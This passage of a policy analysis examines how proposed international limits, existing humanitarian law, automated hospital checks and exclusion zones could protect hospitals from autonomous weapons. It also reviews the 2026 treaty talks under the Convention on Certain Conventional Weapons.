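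The limit on target types would do the most to keep hospitals from becoming targets. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a hotel becomes one only while troops are using it. A hospital's status also depends on its use, and the ICRC doubts that a programmed target description can capture such changes. It says a weapon triggered by the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that looks for the utility trucks soldiers have borrowed may well hit fleeing civilians. Under this limit, people would have to handle the warning, deadline and reassessment, using other weapons.

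Limits on place and area are meant to protect hospitals from strikes on tanks parked beside them, and to protect armoured ambulances that have the same hull as a troop carrier. Gaza has about one hospital for every ten square kilometres. If the hospitals were scattered at random, a weapon's search area of one square kilometre would have about a 9 per cent chance of containing a hospital, and an area of ten square kilometres about a 63 per cent chance.

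A commander who checks an area only for civilians could still overlook an army field hospital near the front, which may hold only wounded soldiers and military medics. The hospital should count as a civilian object, since the ICRC defines that as anything that is not a military objective, but a treaty should mention medical units by name so that commanders don't miss them.

According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons roughly within the limits it proposes, against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under supervision. The limits would therefore restrict armed forces little today. They would restrict them more in future, because armed forces are developing weapons that search over land for a wider range of targets.

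The proposal also does not cover decision-support systems. As far as anyone has disclosed, people chose the targets at Kunduz, Nasser, Gandhi Hospital and Minab, so none of those strikes would have broken the proposed limits. The limits mainly guard against a danger that is still growing.

### Existing law and better sensors

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the treaty talks in November 2026, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia contended that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. They are right that existing law protects hospitals, since the Geneva Conventions apply whatever the weapon. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, but replies that states disagree about which limits follow from it. In the dispute over warnings, for example, two armies could both promise to follow the law on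 hospitals, yet one could program its weapons to fire back without warning when attacked from a hospital, while the other forbade it.

The American rules are the most detailed example of allowing such weapons under existing law. Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version was apparently still in force in late September 2026, does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or any place of use. Weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and must keep to the time, area and other limits their commander intends. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks do not need the directive's senior review.

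The United States and the ICRC both accept limits on time and area, but the directive lets the commander decide how large those limits are. One commander might let a weapon operate for ten minutes over open sea, and another for six hours over a town. How well the chosen limits protect hospitals depends on how well the commander knows where the hospitals are.

The humanitarian case for allowing such weapons where hospitals may be is stronger than its critics often admit. Devitt and colleagues' example of the marked hospitals in Yemen shows how software might catch what a crew misses. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has long argued that a robot can hold its fire when it is uncertain because it doesn't need to protect itself. This matters for the hardest case in the law on warnings, a gunman firing from a hospital window. Soldiers under fire may have to shoot back at once, but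 a machine could wait for the warning's deadline to pass. It might be destroyed while waiting, but that would be a far smaller loss than a soldier's death.

However, this argument applies only to a machine programmed to wait, and an army might prefer one that shoots first. The argument is also easier to make for a remotely controlled robot, which keeps the risk to soldiers just as low and leaves the decision with a person.

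A lower error rate may not mean fewer hospitals are hit, either. Suppose crews carry out 1,000 strikes and five of them hit hospitals. If machines halve that rate but are so cheap that the army carries out 3,000 strikes, they will hit seven or eight. Those who would allow these weapons usually compare errors per strike. That is the right way to compare two systems, but predicting how many hospitals will be hit in a war also requires estimating the number of strikes.

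### Banning weapons that nobody can predict

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants new law to ensure human control over the use of force. The ICRC also wants a treaty, which would ban weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. It compares using an unpredictable weapon to "blind firing". It is especially worried about machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour after activation, and about swarms whose members interact in unplanned ways.

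The ban on targeting people would help hospitals, because a weapon that targets armed people could attack the lawful guard at the entrance, or a wounded fighter whose friends are carrying him in with his rifle. The ICRC points out that a soldier can go from lawful target to protected casualty within seconds, and that the signs of this change depend on context.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because a weapon can be entirely predictable and still be very dangerous to hospitals. The ICRC treats landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Mines work in a well-understood way, but they will explode under an ambulance as readily as under a truck. Predicting a weapon's effects protects a hospital only if someone then decides not to use the weapon near it.

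A broad ban could also remove a useful safeguard. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects. But a detector that recognises red crosses also relies on machine learning, and nobody can fully explain why it recognises one cross and misses another. If the detector can only call off attacks, as in the veto designs, its mistakes cause no additional strikes. A treaty could forbid opaque software from selecting targets but still allow it to stop an attack, provided the rest of the weapon met the rules without it.

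### Where the treaty talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, has pushed for faster progress but cannot bind states on this. Its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. A similar resolution passed a year earlier by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to United Nations figures. Support has stayed overwhelming, but the number of states voting against has doubled. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), which covers the earlier committee vote on the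 2025 text, reports that the text called on the Convention's members to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations.

The Irish Times (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called for negotiations on a binding treaty to "begin now". The Convention's expert group was about to hold its final session before the Review Conference. In a working paper for that session, the ICRC (2026) supported the group's draft but asked the group to add a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The draft therefore still lacked that limit on targets, the provision that would most clearly stop anyone from programming a weapon to attack hospitals.

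On 5 September the group agreed on a text. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards possible treaty talks, while Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) calls it heavily watered down. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, is the most detailed.

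Early that week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. JURIST reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the supporters, and that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone from the text.

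The expert group has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide whether it should be binding only after they have drafted it. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The mandate keeps every military power in the talks, but it doesn't commit any of them to binding rules or to any rule about hospitals.

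Løvold thinks that states that want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the Convention. States have done this before with landmines. The Convention's members tightened its rules on mines in 1996, but most states found the result too weak, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. The ICRC credits that treaty with vastly reducing the number of victims, though it acknowledges that some military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their adversaries do.

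A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. American and Israeli forces carried out the strikes at Kunduz, Nasser and Gandhi Hospital, and a treaty would not bind either country unless it joined. The treaty could still make such weapons harder to buy or justify in public.

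### Could skipping a hospital check break the law?

Existing law may already require some of the protection that a treaty would add, because what counts as a feasible precaution depends partly on the attacker's equipment. Applied to an automatic hospital check, the argument has four steps:

1. Attackers must take every practicable step to verify that a target is lawful.
2. They must use information from all the sources reasonably available to them.
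3. A program can compare an aim point with a current list of hospitals in less than a second.
4. A commander who has the program and the time to use it, but does not, has therefore omitted a practicable step.

On this reasoning, skipping the check could be a breach even if the building turns out to be a barracks, because the duty concerns what attackers do beforehand. No court has tested this argument yet, but it is convincing for a force that already has the software. At Kunduz, the headquarters staff had the no-strike list and the coordinates. Central Command has since put the no-strike database on its aircraft and, after Minab, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. After another mistake, it will find it harder to argue that such checks were impracticable.

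The argument is weaker against a force that doesn't have the software. Lawyers generally hold that an army doesn't have to buy precision-guided bombs, but may have to use them in a town if it has them. If hospital checks follow the same rule, a rich army has stricter duties than a poor one, and a cynical government might avoid buying the software to escape those duties. A treaty or a national law could prevent this by making the check compulsory. Software that compares coordinates would be cheap, but sensors on every small drone would cost much more.

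False alarms also complicate the duty. A check that wrongly stops many lawful strikes may not be practicable for troops under fire. But when a strike is planned in advance, having to spend ten minutes reviewing each alarm is a weak reason to switch the check off.

Checking a target against a list of hospitals does not make a strike lawful. The ICRC holds that a weapon's technical features do not by themselves fulfil the duty of precaution. If the list is missing hospitals, finding no match is weak evidence that no hospital is there, and a commander with other reasons for doubt must still investigate.

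The same duty can also count against using an autonomous weapon at all. If an attacker could instead use a weapon that lets a person warn the hospital, hear its answer and call off the strike, the ICRC thinks the law may require that choice. Better sensors can improve supervised weapons too, so they do not on their own justify choosing an autonomous one.

### Exclusion zones in a city

An exclusion zone would forbid autonomous weapons within a set distance of any known hospital. The Geneva Conventions already let warring parties agree on hospital zones, but the model agreement attached to the Fourth Convention expects those zones to be thinly populated and far from all military objectives, and few city hospitals are in such places. A zone that restricts only autonomous weapons is more realistic, because enemy forces don't have to leave it.

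The radius of an exclusion zone around a hospital has to cover the blast and any error in the weapon's sensors or navigation. The gunship at Kunduz was at one point more than 300 metres off, and the lethal radius of a 2,000-pound bomb would add about another 300 metres. The table shows how much of Gaza's 365 square kilometres the zones around its 36 hospitals would cover. The figures are upper limits because some zones would overlap or extend beyond the border.

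| Radius | Area covered | Share of Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 10 km² | 3% |
| 600 metres | 41 km² | 11% |
| 1 kilometre | 113 km² | 31% |

Adding 100 clinics at a radius of 600 metres would raise the total to as much as 154 square kilometres, or 42 per cent. The zone can be much smaller for a small warhead with accurate guidance, but it must be larger for a weapon that searches for its own target, because the weapon's whole search area has to stay outside. In a dense city, zones wide enough to be safe soon merge, which comes close to banning such weapons there.

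Zones also fail to protect the hospitals that most need them, because nobody can draw one around a clinic that isn't on any list. As with beacons, commanders may also assume that any place outside a zone has no hospital. It would be safer to forbid autonomous weapons everywhere except in areas that people had recently examined and found free of hospitals and other civilian sites, with each permission expiring after a few hours. Weapons would then stay switched off wherever there was no record of a recent check.

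This rule would be easier to meet in empty places than in cities. Analysts can check a square kilometre of open sea or desert in minutes. A square kilometre of city might contain 1,000 buildings and, at ten minutes each, take 167 hours to check, by which time the first results would be out of date. The rule would therefore keep these weapons out of most towns, as the ICRC wants, but an army could still use them in a town if it had done the checks.

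The main humanitarian objection to the zone is that commanders may replace the forbidden weapon with something worse. An autonomous drone with a small warhead could do less damage near a hospital than an artillery barrage. The same problem arose with the Convention's protocol on incendiary weapons, which forbids dropping them from aircraft on targets within a concentration of civilians. The United States reserved the right to do so when it judges that the alternatives would cause more harm. That exception leaves the decision to the attacker, who is not impartial. It is better to keep the zone and apply the ordinary rules to the barrage as well, since those rules would often make a barrage beside a hospital unlawful.

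Armed forces also want autonomy because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that only locks on to a target a person has already chosen is not an autonomous weapon, so it could finish an attack on a tank after losing contact. But nobody could then call off the attack if the tank stopped at a hospital's ambulance entrance. A rule for cities should cover this case too, for example by requiring the drone to break off if its target enters a hospital's zone.
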